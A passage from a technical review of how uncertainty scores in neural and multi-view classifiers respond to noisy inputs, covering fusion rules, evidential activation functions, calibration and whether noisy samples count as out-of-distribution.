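Pixels have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. It applies more naturally to the lists of features used in multi-view tests, which usually have no such limits. With pixels kept in their normal range, the same networks were less confident on noise than on ordinary test images: 0.46 against 0.99 for the MNIST network and 0.83 against 0.95 for the CIFAR-10 one. Hein and colleagues then searched for changes to each noise image, of at most 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, that would make the networks most confident. Mean confidence rose to 1.000 for all four networks, though the altered images still looked nothing like digits or objects. The lower confidence therefore held for typical noise images, but not for images without content in general.

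Using several networks helps only to a limited extent. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves that, under a similar condition on the linear coefficients, four common uncertainty scores settle at fixed values as a single feature grows without limit: the largest softmax probability, the entropy, the variance of the class probabilities and the mutual information. The proof covers single networks, ensembles and dropout (the random switching-off of units).

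The value at which uncertainty stops changing need not be low. Far from the data, each network in an ensemble typically gives all of its probability to one class, so the ensemble's uncertainty depends only on how many networks choose each class. In an ensemble of five, entropy and mutual information are both zero if all the networks choose the same class, and both 0.67 if they split three to two. Once the networks have reached this state, adding more noise in the same direction doesn't change the uncertainty. Ulmer and Cinà also plotted uncertainty for a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons and found large open-ended areas where it was constant. The pattern was weaker for an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

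Softmax probabilities can also hide disagreement that is visible in the logits. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, point out that if the average probability of a class is μ, its variance across networks is at most μ(1 − μ). This bound goes to zero as μ approaches 0 or 1, however much the logits differ. For example, log-odds of 5 and 50 from two networks represent very different strengths of evidence, but the corresponding probabilities are 0.993 and 1.000. Mutual information has the same limitation, because it can't exceed the entropy of the average prediction.

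An experimenter can test whether a score responds to the length of the input vector or to the loss of information by multiplying the clean features by a constant to make them as long as the noisy ones. This loses no information, since dividing by the constant recovers the original. If the score changes about as much as it does with noise, length probably explains most of the change. The opposite control is to shrink each noisy input to the length of its clean original, which does not restore the lost information.

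### Drift towards a constant prediction

Many image classifiers become less confident when their inputs are noisy. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often approach a constant close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained in the usual way, that best prediction gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data. With ten equally common classes, each gets 10 percent, which produces the highest possible entropy.

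They tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with both artificial and natural shifts. To measure the size of a shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the shifted data from the training data. Its score was 0.5 if the two were indistinguishable and 1 if it could separate them perfectly. The higher this score, the closer the predictions generally were to the constant.

Kang and colleagues then rotated or added noise to the inputs of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and examined the networks' layers. In the later layers, the part of the signal that came from the input shrank as the shift grew, and this effect strengthened with depth. Trained weights respond mainly to a few directions that are common in the training data, and the features of a shifted input lie increasingly outside them. This leaves the biases, which are constants that each layer adds whatever the input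 is. The output calculated from the biases alone closely matched the best constant prediction. Kang and colleagues found similar patterns in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in networks with and without layers that normalise the signal.

Kang and colleagues also trained networks that predict a number together with a variance, and the predicted variance rose with the shift. Shrinking outputs alone would not explain that rise, which suggests that the effect is not just due to smaller logits making softmax probabilities more even, as they always do.

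The drift occurs because the signal fades and the constants are left over. Nothing in this mechanism measures how unusual the input is, so the drift doesn't show that the model recognises that it doesn't know. The end point is still sensible if the test data have the same mix of classes as the training data, because class frequencies are the right prediction for an input that carries no information. If 90 percent of the training birds belong to one species, the drift leads to 90 percent confidence in that species. That confidence would be correct on average for a test set with the same mix, but badly wrong for one with equal numbers of each species. With such unbalanced training data, noise could even lower the reported uncertainty, if the clean predictions were less confident than 90 percent.

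Kang and colleagues also showed that the constant depends on what the network has to predict. They rewarded a CIFAR-10 model with +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A network trained to predict these rewards has a best constant of −3.5 for each class and 0 for declining, and it declined more often as noise increased. An ordinary classifier trained on the same task never declined, because declining is never the best action when the label is known. This suggests testing for drift by training the same network twice with different class proportions and giving both copies the same noisy inputs. If each copy's predictions move towards the class proportions it was trained on, drift explains the change.

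Predictions do not always drift toward the constant. When Kang and colleagues altered digits to mislead an MNIST classifier, the signal in its layers grew and its predictions moved away from the constant. In a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, blurring moved predictions closer to the constant, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, moved them further away. The network predicted higher ages for noisier faces, and the researchers suggest that it may have treated rough texture as wrinkles. The direction in which uncertainty moves can therefore depend on whether the noise resembles something the network uses.

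This drift is compatible with the theorem about ReLU networks because the two describe different conditions. The gap between the logits depends on the input's length (its norm) and on how well its direction fits the trained weights. Noise worsens the fit, which lowers confidence, but it also lengthens the input, which raises confidence. The length can grow little when inputs are pixels, which have a limited range, or when their norm is at most 1, as the theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues assumes. With unbounded features and noise at σ = 10, the extra length may well have the larger effect. Rescaling the data after adding the noise removes that extra length, so the order of these two steps could determine whether uncertainty rises or falls, as well as how accurate the model appears.

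### How evidential outputs depend on the activation function

Evidential networks have a further complication, because something has to turn their raw outputs into evidence that is never negative. The usual choices for a raw output o are

- ReLU: e = max(0, o)
- softplus: e = log(1 + e^o)
- exponential: e = e^o

(On the right-hand side, e is the constant 2.718….) Han and colleagues used ReLU in their 2021 model, as Sensoy and colleagues had done. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024), researchers prefer softplus or the exponential in most recent work. The choice of function greatly affects the uncertainty mass u, as the following calculation for ten classes shows.

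| Raw outputs | u with ReLU | u with softplus | u with exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at −5 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All at 0 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| One at 5, the others at −5 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| One at 10, the others at −10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |

If noise weakens the signal until all raw outputs are near zero, a ReLU model gives the greatest possible uncertainty, while an exponential model gives 0.50. A value of 0.50 would still be a clear rise for an exponential model whose clean inputs give values like those in the third row. If the noise instead lengthens the feature vectors and doubles the raw outputs, as between the last two rows, u falls with all three functions, but by far the most with the exponential.

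Very strong noise tends to push u toward 0 or 1. In a network of ReLUs and linear layers, the raw outputs eventually grow or fall in proportion to σ. If even one output grows, its evidence grows without limit and u approaches 0. If all of them fall, the evidence vanishes and u approaches 1. The result can differ from one draw of the noise to the next, so the average u partly reflects how many draws end near 0 and how many near 1.

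A u of 1 may reflect a default of low evidence rather than detection of an unfamiliar input. In *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, Pandey and Yu (2023) write that a reasonable evidential model should give zero evidence to unseen, difficult and out-of-distribution samples. In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025) describe high uncertainty far from the training data as an intentional part of the design. This uncertainty comes from a training penalty that pushes the evidence for wrong classes towards zero. The penalty makes low evidence a plausible default, but it acts only on the training inputs, so it can't guarantee low evidence for noisy ones.

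The same papers show that zero evidence can also come from a failure in training. A network adjusts its weights according to the gradient of its loss, which includes the slope of the activation function. ReLU's slope is zero for negative raw outputs, so if all raw outputs for a training sample are negative, the network can't learn from that sample, even though its label is available. Pandey and colleagues demonstrated this by training a ReLU evidential model on only four MNIST digits, without the penalty on wrong evidence, and comparing it with a standard softmax network. The evidential model's accuracy on those four digits rose to 50 percent and stayed there because two of the digits had ended up with zero evidence.

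The model therefore had the greatest possible uncertainty about two of the four images, even though it had trained on all four. The problem also occurs beyond toy examples. On CIFAR-100, a ReLU evidential model reached about 36 percent accuracy, nearly 40 points below a standard softmax model, and Pandey and colleagues attribute the gap to this failure to learn.

Softplus and the exponential reduce the problem but do not remove it. At a raw output of −1 their slopes are 0.27 and 0.37, and at −5 both are below 0.01. Pandey and colleagues propose adding a term to the loss that raises the evidence for the correct class when that evidence is low, with the most weight when u is near 1. They also propose an activation that is exponential for negative raw outputs and linear for positive ones, to keep the evidence from exploding. Both changes would shift the density curves in a noise test, even if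 the network's ability to detect noise stayed the same.

Two checks would help to interpret a rise in u. Experimenters can count the clean training samples with u near 1 and check whether the network has failed to learn them. They can also retrain the model with another activation function and repeat the test on the same noisy inputs. If u changes a lot while the errors stay about the same, the size of the rise reflects the activation function more than the inputs.

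### Models that measure distance

A different approach is to build the distance from the training data into the model. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose logits are weighted sums of terms of the form

exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

where xₗ is a training point and γ determines how quickly its influence fades. Far from every training point all of these terms vanish, the logits become equal, and each of the K classes receives a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues also worked out how far is far enough. Let A be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. Every probability is within δ of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training point is at least

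(1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kδ))

With γ = 1, A = 10 and ten classes, all probabilities are between 9 and 11 percent at any distance above about 2.2.

Gaussian processes work in a similar way. Before training, a Gaussian process's prediction is its prior, which here has the same average output for every class and a large variance. Training points change its predictions only for inputs similar to them. Jung and colleagues, in *Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-view Data*, give each view its own Gaussian process and measure similarity with exp(−D²/2ℓ²), where D is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is a length-scale learned in training. For an input far from all the training points, the similarity is practically zero, so the prediction returns to the prior.

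Such a model responds to Gaussian noise much as the simple distance score described at the beginning does, because the squared distance to every training point grows by about σ²d, where d is the number of features. If d is 1,024 and ℓ is 32, all similarities shrink by a factor of about exp(−σ²/2), which is 0.61 at σ = 1, 0.14 at σ = 2 and 0.000004 at σ = 5. The uncertainty has to rise, so the noise test mostly confirms the kernel's formula.

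Of the mechanisms in this section, this one comes closest to detecting unfamiliar inputs, because the model measures how much an input differs from the training data. Jung and colleagues illustrated the benefit on a two-class half-moons dataset with several views. The evidential model from 2021 was overconfident far from its decision boundary, so its uncertainty could not separate outlying points from ordinary ones, whereas the Gaussian process was uncertain about the outlying points. Jung and colleagues attribute the difference to the evidential model's lack of *distance awareness*.

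But an unfamiliar input can still be informative, as the example with two bird species showed. At σ = 3, the similarities would fall to about 1 percent of their former values, while the best classifier would still identify 84 percent of the birds correctly. A distance-based model can adjust its length-scale, but Jung and colleagues' model learns only one per view, so it can't ignore individual features unrelated to the class.

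The guarantee also holds only in the space where the model measures distance. If a neural network first turns a photograph into features, noise in the photograph has to pass through that network. The later layers may weaken the signal, as Kang and colleagues observed, and the features of noisy photographs could then end up close together and not especially far from those of the training data. Adding noise directly to the features bypasses the network, which makes the test easier for a distance-based model.

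To separate the effects of distance and lost information, a researcher could train a classifier on the original features plus an equal number of random ones unrelated to the label. At test time, the researcher would add noise with the same σ to only the original features in half of the samples and only the random features in the other half. If both sets of features have the same scale, both kinds of noise move the input equally far from the training data, but only noise in the original features hides the class. An ideal predictor would therefore become less certain only when the original features are noisy, while a score based on distance alone would rise by about the same amount in both halves.

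## How combining views changes the reported uncertainty

The effects described so far happen inside a single network. A multi-view classifier usually has one network per view and merges their outputs with a fusion rule, and most papers that run the noise test plot only the merged uncertainty. The density curves in these papers therefore depend on the fusion rule, the clean views and the noisy view. With the same networks and noise, one rule can triple the merged uncertainty while another leaves it unchanged.

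### The fusion rules

Take two views, A and B. In view A, class k has belief mass aₖ and the uncertainty mass is u_A. In view B, the corresponding values are bₖ and u_B. Han and colleagues merge the two with a shortened form of Dempster's rule, a formula from the 1960s for combining evidence from separate sources:

C = Σ aᵢbⱼ, over all pairs of different classes i and j

belief in class k = (aₖbₖ + aₖu_B + bₖu_A) / (1 − C)

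u = u_A u_B / (1 − C)

A class receives belief when both views assign mass to it, or when one view does and the other has mass not assigned to any class. C is the mass on contradictory pairs, such as albatross from the photograph and gull from the description. The rule discards this mass and divides the rest by 1 − C, so the total is one again.

The rule is easier to follow in terms of evidence. A belief mass divided by u equals the evidence for that class divided by K, the number of classes, so the formulas reduce to

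e = e_A + e_B + e_A e_B / K

for each class. The fused evidence is the sum of the two views' evidence plus a bonus for agreement, which is zero unless both views have evidence for the same class. Cumulative fusion, another common rule, leaves out the bonus and only adds the evidence.

Belief averaging, the rule in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, takes the mean of the evidence instead:

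e = (e_A + e_B) / 2

u = 2u_A u_B / (u_A + u_B)

This u is the harmonic mean of the two uncertainties, so it is never more than twice the smaller one. *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues, 2025) shows that averaging V views at once also gives the harmonic mean, u = V / Σ(1/uᵥ).

They also point out that the 2024 method averages views one pair at a time, which halves the weight of all earlier views at each step. Evidence of 3, 5 and 10 gives 7 in that order and 5.25 in the reverse order. The order of the views also affects the noise test. Suppose three views each have evidence of 8 for the correct one of two classes, and noise removes all the evidence from one of them. The fused u rises from 0.20 to 0.25 if the noisy view comes first, but to 0.33 if it comes last.

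Bezirganyan and colleagues proposed discounted belief fusion (DBF), which reduces the beliefs of conflicting views before averaging them:

1. Convert each view's output to class probabilities, pₖ = bₖ + u/K.
2. For each pair of views, add up the absolute differences between their probabilities, halve the sum, and multiply it by (1 − u_A)(1 − u_B). This is the degree of conflict, DC. It is large only if both views are confident and their probabilities differ.
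3. Calculate the pair's agreement, (1 − DC^λ)^(1/λ), where λ is a setting. A view's reliability η is the product of its agreements with all the other views.
4. Multiply the view's belief masses by η. Its uncertainty becomes 1 − η + ηu.
5. Average the adjusted views.

A higher λ makes the discount milder.

Some models use a product of experts, which multiplies the views' probabilities and rescales the result to sum to one. *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion of Gaussian Process Predictions* (2014) explains that a single view can then veto an outcome by giving it a very low probability. When the views output normal distributions with variances v_A and v_B, the product has variance 1 / (1/v_A + 1/v_B). Variances of 1 and 4 give 0.8, which is lower than either, even if the two means disagree. With class probabilities, disagreement does affect the uncertainty. Multiplying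 (0.9, 0.1) by (0.1, 0.9) and rescaling gives each class 50 percent.

### A clean view and a noisy one

Suppose there are two classes and view A is clean, with belief masses (0.8, 0) and u = 0.2. The table shows the fused u for three versions of view B.

| View B | Dempster's rule | Averaging | DBF, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and agreeing: (0.8, 0), u = 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Noisy, with no evidence: (0, 0), u = 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
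| Noisy and confidently wrong: (0, 0.8), u = 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

A belief of 0.8 with u = 0.2 corresponds to evidence of 8. When the views agree, Dempster's rule gives fused evidence of 8 + 8 + 64/2 = 48, and u is 2/50. When B has no evidence, the fused evidence is A's 8, and u is 2/10. When B is confidently wrong, each class has evidence of 8 and the product term is zero, so u is 2/18.

DBF differs from averaging only in the last row. The two views' probabilities there are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), so half the sum of their absolute differences is 0.8. Multiplying this by both views' certainties (1 − 0.2 = 0.8 each) gives a degree of conflict of 0.512 and a reliability of 0.488. Each view's uncertainty then rises from 0.2 to 1 − 0.488 + 0.488 × 0.2 = 0.61. With λ = 3 it would rise only to 0.24, so the size of the rise depends heavily on λ.

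Under Dempster's rule and averaging, noise that removes B's evidence raises u more than noise that makes B confidently wrong. Yet the second kind does more damage to the prediction, because it leaves the two classes tied. All three rules then give each class a probability of 50 percent, so entropy reaches its maximum of 0.69, while u ranges from 0.11 to 0.61 depending on the rule. This noise therefore clearly raises entropy under every rule but doesn't raise u under averaging.

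Which noisy row applies depends on how B's network responds to the noise. Duan and colleagues expect noisy views to have high uncertainty and mismatched views to be confident and contradictory, as do Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) in *Evidential Deep Partial Multi-View Classification With Discount Fusion*. But strong noise can also make a network more confident, as the single-network examples showed. The fused result then resembles the last row.

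Duan and colleagues designed their own rule to handle both cases. It weights each view in proportion to exp((1 − u)(1 − o)), where o measures how much the view's output differs from the others' on average. With only two views, o is the same for both, so it cannot show which one is wrong. The exponent also stays between 0 and 1, so even a completely uncertain view gets at least 27 percent of the weight in a pair.

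### Why Dempster's rule never raises uncertainty

Han and colleagues proved, as their Proposition 3.3, that adding another view under Dempster's rule never raises u. Since all the products of masses from the two views sum to one,

1 − C = Σ aₖbₖ + u_A + u_B − u_A u_B

Since 1 − C is at least u_B, u_A u_B / (1 − C) can't exceed u_A. The evidence formula leads to the same conclusion, because the rule only adds evidence and more evidence lowers u.

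In the same paper, Han and colleagues write that both C and u increase when views conflict. This is compatible with the proposition because the two statements use different baselines. In the example, conflict raises u to 0.11, from the 0.04 it would have been if the views had agreed. The proposition compares the fused result with view A alone, and 0.11 is still below A's 0.20. A model with this rule therefore becomes more certain after seeing a second view that confidently contradicts the first.

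*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) proves the same property for cumulative fusion. Dempster's rule is also still in use. *Compass* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to images of cracks in industrial structures, where some sensors may fail.

For the noise test, the proposition means that a clean view limits how high the fused uncertainty can go. If the description of a bird gives u = 0.02, noise in the photograph cannot raise the fused u above 0.02 under Dempster's rule, or above about 0.04 under averaging. If a paper that uses Dempster's rule shows noisy samples with u close to 1, every view of those samples must have had a u close to 1. Either the noise affected all of the views, or the clean ones were already very uncertain.

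The rise in uncertainty is harder to see with more views. If six agreeing views each have u = 0.2, Dempster's rule gives a combined uncertainty of 0.00006, which rises to 0.0003 if one view loses all its evidence. That is a fivefold increase, but it would be invisible on a plot from 0 to 1. Averaging the views' evidence instead gives a rise from 0.20 to 0.23.

Combining opinions can shrink u in this way even when they conflict. Huang and colleagues give an example with five opinions about three classes, in which three opinions favour the first class, one strongly favours the second and one strongly favours the third. They report that Dempster's rule favours the third class, with an uncertainty of 0.133. But applying the formula to their five opinions gives a belief of 0.89 in the first class and a u of only 0.0002, so the reported figure understates how certain the rule becomes.

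### Counting the same evidence twice

The agreement bonus makes sense if the views are independent sources. If view B is an exact copy of view A, it adds no information, but Dempster's rule still lowers u from 0.20 to 0.04. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification* that existing fusion rules generally have this flaw. Correlated views lead to overconfidence when they are confident, but when they are uncertain they can have the opposite effect and outweigh a third view that has useful evidence.

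This could produce a misleading pass in the noise test. Suppose an experimenter adds noise to the copy until it provides no evidence. The fused u rises from 0.04 to 0.20 because the noise removes the double counting that made the clean value too low. The correct value is 0.20 in both cases, since A is the only source of information. Views in the standard datasets are not exact copies, but most are computed from the same picture or video, so some double counting is likely.

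Wang and colleagues compare the evidence from each pair of views and discount views whose evidence is similar. They also train a network to set the final weights for each sample. On six datasets, their method's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 11.9 percent smaller than that of the strongest alternatives. At the strongest correlation between views that they tested, its accuracy fell by 3.4 percent, compared with 7.5 to 35.7 percent for other representative methods. But the discount might not help much with noise, because a view with corrupted evidence differs from the others and so isn't discounted. The trained weights then have to limit its influence.

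### Detecting a swapped view

Bezirganyan and colleagues tested whether fused uncertainty can reveal conflict between views. They trained models with several fusion rules on five datasets, then replaced one view of each test sample with the same view from a sample of another class. For example, a bird's photograph might be paired with a description of a different species. They then measured how well the fused uncertainty separated the altered samples from the clean ones. The table gives average AUROCs over ten runs and the accuracy of the DBF model in percent.

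| Dataset | AUROC, Dempster's rule | AUROC, averaging | AUROC, DBF | DBF accuracy, clean | DBF accuracy, one view swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | 0.72 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 99.3 | 61.5 |
| Handwritten | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| PIE | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 93.9 | 90.3 |
| CUB | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 89.3 | 52.3 |
| Scene15 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 73.1 | 57.8 |

Averaging separates swapped samples from clean ones about as well as chance on four datasets. This is consistent with the worked example, where averaging gave an uncertainty of 0.20 whether the views agreed or conflicted. On PIE, Dempster's rule and averaging score well below 0.5, so the swapped samples usually had lower uncertainty than the clean ones. DBF separates the two groups perfectly on Caltech and fairly well on Handwritten and PIE, but it barely separates them on CUB and doesn't separate them on Scene15.

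Bezirganyan and colleagues explain the failures by looking at each view's uncertainty before fusion. On Caltech, all views are very confident, so swapping one creates high conflict. On Scene15, all views are uncertain, and DBF measures little conflict between uncertain views. On CUB, one view is confident and the other is not, which also keeps the measured conflict low.

In a two-class calculation where both views have u = 0.7, DBF gives a combined uncertainty of 0.70 when they agree and 0.71 when they support opposite classes. If one view has u = 0.2 and the other u = 0.9, the combined uncertainty is 0.36 when they agree and 0.37 when they support opposite classes.

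The networks in this comparison also differ in activation function, not just in fusion rule. The DBF networks used an exponential function to produce their evidence, while the networks for the other rules used softplus, as in earlier work. With softplus, DBF's score falls from 0.71 to 0.34 on PIE, no better than the other rules, and from 0.80 to 0.68 on Handwritten. On Caltech it stays high, at 0.95. The exponential function alone doesn't explain DBF's higher score on PIE, because averaging scored only 0.31 there with the same function. According to Bezirganyan and colleagues, softplus tends to produce little evidence and therefore high uncertainty in every view, which would leave DBF with little conflict to detect.

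On Handwritten, swapping one of six views left accuracy unchanged, but uncertainty rose enough to identify most of the altered samples. Accuracy fell by similar amounts on Caltech and CUB, 38 and 37 percentage points, but uncertainty identified the altered samples on Caltech and hardly changed on CUB. DBF's uncertainty can therefore be useful for detecting mismatched views, but how well it detects a swap is a poor guide to how many errors the swap causes.

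The results are also weak evidence of how DBF responds to Gaussian noise, because a swapped view is a real input that supports the wrong class, as in the last row of the worked example. If noise instead leaves a view with no evidence, the degree of conflict is zero and DBF gives the same result as averaging.

### Should the combined uncertainty rise at all?

If a bird's written description is enough to identify the species but its photograph is ruined by noise, one view is that the combined uncertainty should stay low. An ideal predictor can ignore the photograph, so on average it should be no more uncertain than it would be with the description alone, and that uncertainty is close to zero here. A model that became much less certain would send correct answers to a human reviewer unnecessarily.

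Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, propose a principle that supports this answer: a model's confidence should not increase when one modality is removed, even if that modality is noisy. Adding a noisy photograph to the description should therefore never make the model less confident. Dempster's rule meets this condition when the noisy view has no evidence, since u is 0.20 with or without it. Averaging does not, because adding the noisy view raises u from 0.20 to 0.33.

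Ma and colleagues found that, on a large share of test samples, three existing multimodal classifiers broke the principle that removing a modality should not raise confidence. The modality whose removal raised confidence varied between samples, so giving one modality less weight overall would not solve the problem. The researchers added a penalty in training for every such increase. The penalty does not require confidence to fall, because a model can sometimes classify correctly and confidently without one of its inputs.

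The argument for a rise in uncertainty is that the model doesn't know which view is clean. Suppose the description gives 90 percent to albatross and the photograph gives 90 percent to gull. If the two are independent and equally reliable, and both species are equally common, the right answer is 50 percent each. The photograph has correctly made the model less certain. Removing it would raise confidence to 90 percent, which would violate the principle of Ma and colleagues. That principle and Proposition 3.3 apply to every sample, but information reduces uncertainty only on average.

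Noise in one view can also be a sign that the others are unreliable, since a faulty camera would affect every view computed from the same picture. Huang and colleagues make a related argument that uncertainty should depend more on the quality of the views than on their number.

These arguments partly concern different uses of the reported uncertainty. If users rely on it to decide how far to trust a prediction, it should follow the error rate and hardly change when the clean view is enough to determine the label. For detecting a broken sensor, the uncertainty of the individual view is a more direct measure, because the fused uncertainty can stay low despite a fault if the clean view gives a confident prediction. Researchers could plot both. The noisy view's uncertainty should rise as the view loses information, while the fused uncertainty should rise only as far as the error rate does. Plotting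 only the fused uncertainty and treating any rise as a success confuses the two uses.

### Whether views report uncertainty on the same scale

All the evidential rules above give more influence to views with more evidence. This assumes that evidence from separately trained networks is on the same scale, but Zhang and colleagues showed that the scale is partly arbitrary. The result of the noise test can therefore depend on which view has the larger evidence values. Suppose two equally accurate views support the correct one of two classes, A with evidence of 8 and B with evidence of 80. Averaging their evidence gives u = 0.04. This rises to only 0.05 if noise removes A's evidence, but to 0.33 if it removes B's.

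Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice using two earlier models, the 2021 model by Han and colleagues and the averaging model from 2024, on four datasets. They grouped each view's predictions by uncertainty and measured the accuracy of each group. Groups with the same uncertainty could have clearly different accuracies in different views.

They then tried to correct the scales, either by calibrating each view's uncertainty on held-out data or by normalising its evidence. Neither worked as well as their solution, a separate "router" network that takes all the views as input and assigns their weights for each sample. On average over six datasets, the router was 0.91 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative that relied on each view's own uncertainty.

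Zhang and colleagues also measured the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, using 1 − u as the confidence. The router's ECE averaged 18.2 percent over eight datasets, compared with 26.5 percent for the best earlier method. The table shows ECE in percent for four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Classes | Dempster's rule (2021 model) | Averaging (2024 model) | Router |
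|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 10 | 13.3 | 64.9 | 5.4 |
| Scene | 15 | 46.1 | 58.6 | 6.9 |
| PIE | 68 | 74.5 | 87.1 | 52.5 |
| Leaves | 100 | 87.6 | 90.4 | 44.4 |

The large errors come mostly from underconfidence. The averaging model classifies 98 percent of the Handwritten digits correctly, so overconfidence can account for at most 2 points of its 64.9-point error. Even the router has an average u of 0.547 on PIE, where it is right 97.65 percent of the time. These results are on clean data, so the uncertainty of such a model is already far too high before a noise test adds any noise.

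One likely reason is the number of classes. Total evidence of 50 gives u = 0.17 with 10 classes but 0.58 with 68, even if all the evidence supports the correct class. Using the largest class probability as the confidence does not help, and gives the router an ECE of 58.8 percent on PIE.

Zhang and colleagues also multiplied each view's features by a random factor between 0.05 and 0.99 at test time. This changes the size of the inputs, as noise does, but removes no information. On PIE, the 2021 model's accuracy fell from 91.3 percent to 88.7 percent with one set of factors and 81.9 percent with another. The router model's accuracy fell from 97.9 percent to 96.1 and 91.7 percent. Zhang and colleagues did not report how u changed, which would have shown how much of its response to noise could be due to input size alone.

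The router's weights may also be less sensitive to individual samples than its design suggests. Views that were more accurate overall tended to receive more weight (average correlation 0.78 on four datasets), but the correlation between a view's weight on a particular sample and whether that view classified the sample correctly was only 0.18. The router had mainly learned which views are usually accurate. To handle noise in a single test sample, it would need to detect when a usually accurate view has failed.

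## Which kind of uncertainty noise should raise

Papers that plot density curves for noisy samples usually count any rise in uncertainty as a success, which assumes that the model should be uncertain about those samples. Researchers who study distribution shift disagree about that, because a noisy picture of a cat still shows a cat.

### Whether a noisy sample is out-of-distribution

Noise is a covariate shift. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most researchers define OOD by the labels, so a sample is OOD only if it belongs to none of the known classes. A noisy image of a cat is therefore not OOD if cat is one of the classifier's classes. Some researchers argue that a system should also detect and reject inputs with covariate shift, because the shift usually causes a large drop in performance. Rejecting them makes most sense when errors are serious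 and a person can take over. For example, a laboratory would want to know that its microscope had gone out of focus even if its classifier still named most cells correctly, since nobody had tested the classifier on blurred cells.

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that treating covariate shift as OOD contradicts machine learning's main goal of generalising beyond the training data. In one of their benchmarks, a classifier learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from the Valencia region and then receives X-rays from other sources, including a hospital in Hannover. The new patients have the same disease, but the machines differ. A detector that rejected all the new X-rays would make the classifier useless outside the region where it was trained. Yang and his co-authors want the detector to accept these X-rays and reject images such as bone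 X-rays, which belong to neither of the classifier's classes.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied this "full-spectrum" approach to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its in-distribution test set includes ordinary photographs, pictures in other styles, and 10,000 corrupted photographs from ImageNet-C, which cover 15 types of damage at five intensities. A detector has to separate all of these from photographs of unknown classes. The paper gives two reasons for not flagging the corrupted photographs. A person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call a blurry dog unknown, and a system that withholds its answer on flagged images loses answers that would have been correct.

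Most detectors did much worse in this setting. On the harder group of unknown classes, the AUROC of the largest softmax probability fell from 0.76 to 0.61. The researchers conclude that detectors are likely to mistake familiar objects in damaged photographs for unknown ones. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) tested seven detectors with thresholds that reject 75 percent of photographs from unknown classes. All seven discarded a larger share of correctly classified images when the images were corrupted or in another style.

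But full-spectrum detection also has a weakness, which is that the detector is supposed to accept images even when the classifier mislabels them. The classifier in *OpenOOD v1.5* was right on 76 percent of ordinary photographs but only 54 percent of the full in-distribution set, so nearly half of the images the detector was supposed to accept would have received a wrong label. *TrustLoRA* (2025) takes a middle position, called failure detection, in which the system accepts correctly classified inputs from known classes and rejects everything else. The table applies the three positions to the bird classifier.

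| Position | Noisy bird, classified correctly | Noisy bird, misclassified | Bird of an unknown species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every shift | High uncertainty | High uncertainty | High uncertainty |
| Full-spectrum detection | Low | Low | High |
| Failure detection | Low | High | High |

Labeling all noisy samples OOD means adopting the view in the first row, which papers usually do without arguing for it. Failure detection fits best when people use the uncertainty to decide whether to trust an answer.

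Part of the disagreement is about what "distribution" means. Zhang, Yang and colleagues formally define a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its samples fall in regions where in-distribution samples practically never occur. Feature vectors with noise of σ = 10 are so much larger in magnitude than clean ones that they would count as OOD by this definition, even though their labels stay the same. The benchmark, however, sorts images by label.

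### Two effects of the same noise

Noise can justify more uncertainty for two reasons. It can hide the features that distinguish the species, which raises aleatoric uncertainty. As shown earlier, aleatoric uncertainty can't fall on average for an ideal predictor when noise is added. Noise also moves the input away from the training data, so a model trained on clean inputs has seen little evidence about whether its rule still works. This adds epistemic uncertainty, which training on noisy inputs would reduce.

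The balance between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the noise level. In the earlier example with 1,024 weak clues, a predictor that knows about the noise can still identify the species easily at σ = 1, so a large rise in uncertainty could only be justified as epistemic. At σ = 10, even a model trained on millions of equally noisy examples should be very uncertain.

A single total score can't show which effect a model has responded to. Two models' scores could both rise from 0.1 to 0.4, one because the model can no longer tell the species apart and the other because the input is unusually long. On other inputs, the first model might stay confident about an unfamiliar bird with clear markings, while the second might be uncertain about any bird photographed in unusual light.

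Researchers could estimate the aleatoric part by training a second classifier on birds with the same noise. If it had enough data and its probabilities were well calibrated, most of its remaining uncertainty would be aleatoric. Any additional uncertainty in the clean-trained model would be a response to unfamiliarity. The clean-trained model can also be less uncertain than the second classifier. In the one-feature example, the clean-trained rule became more confident as the noise grew, so its uncertainty didn't reflect even the aleatoric part.

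### Measuring the two kinds separately

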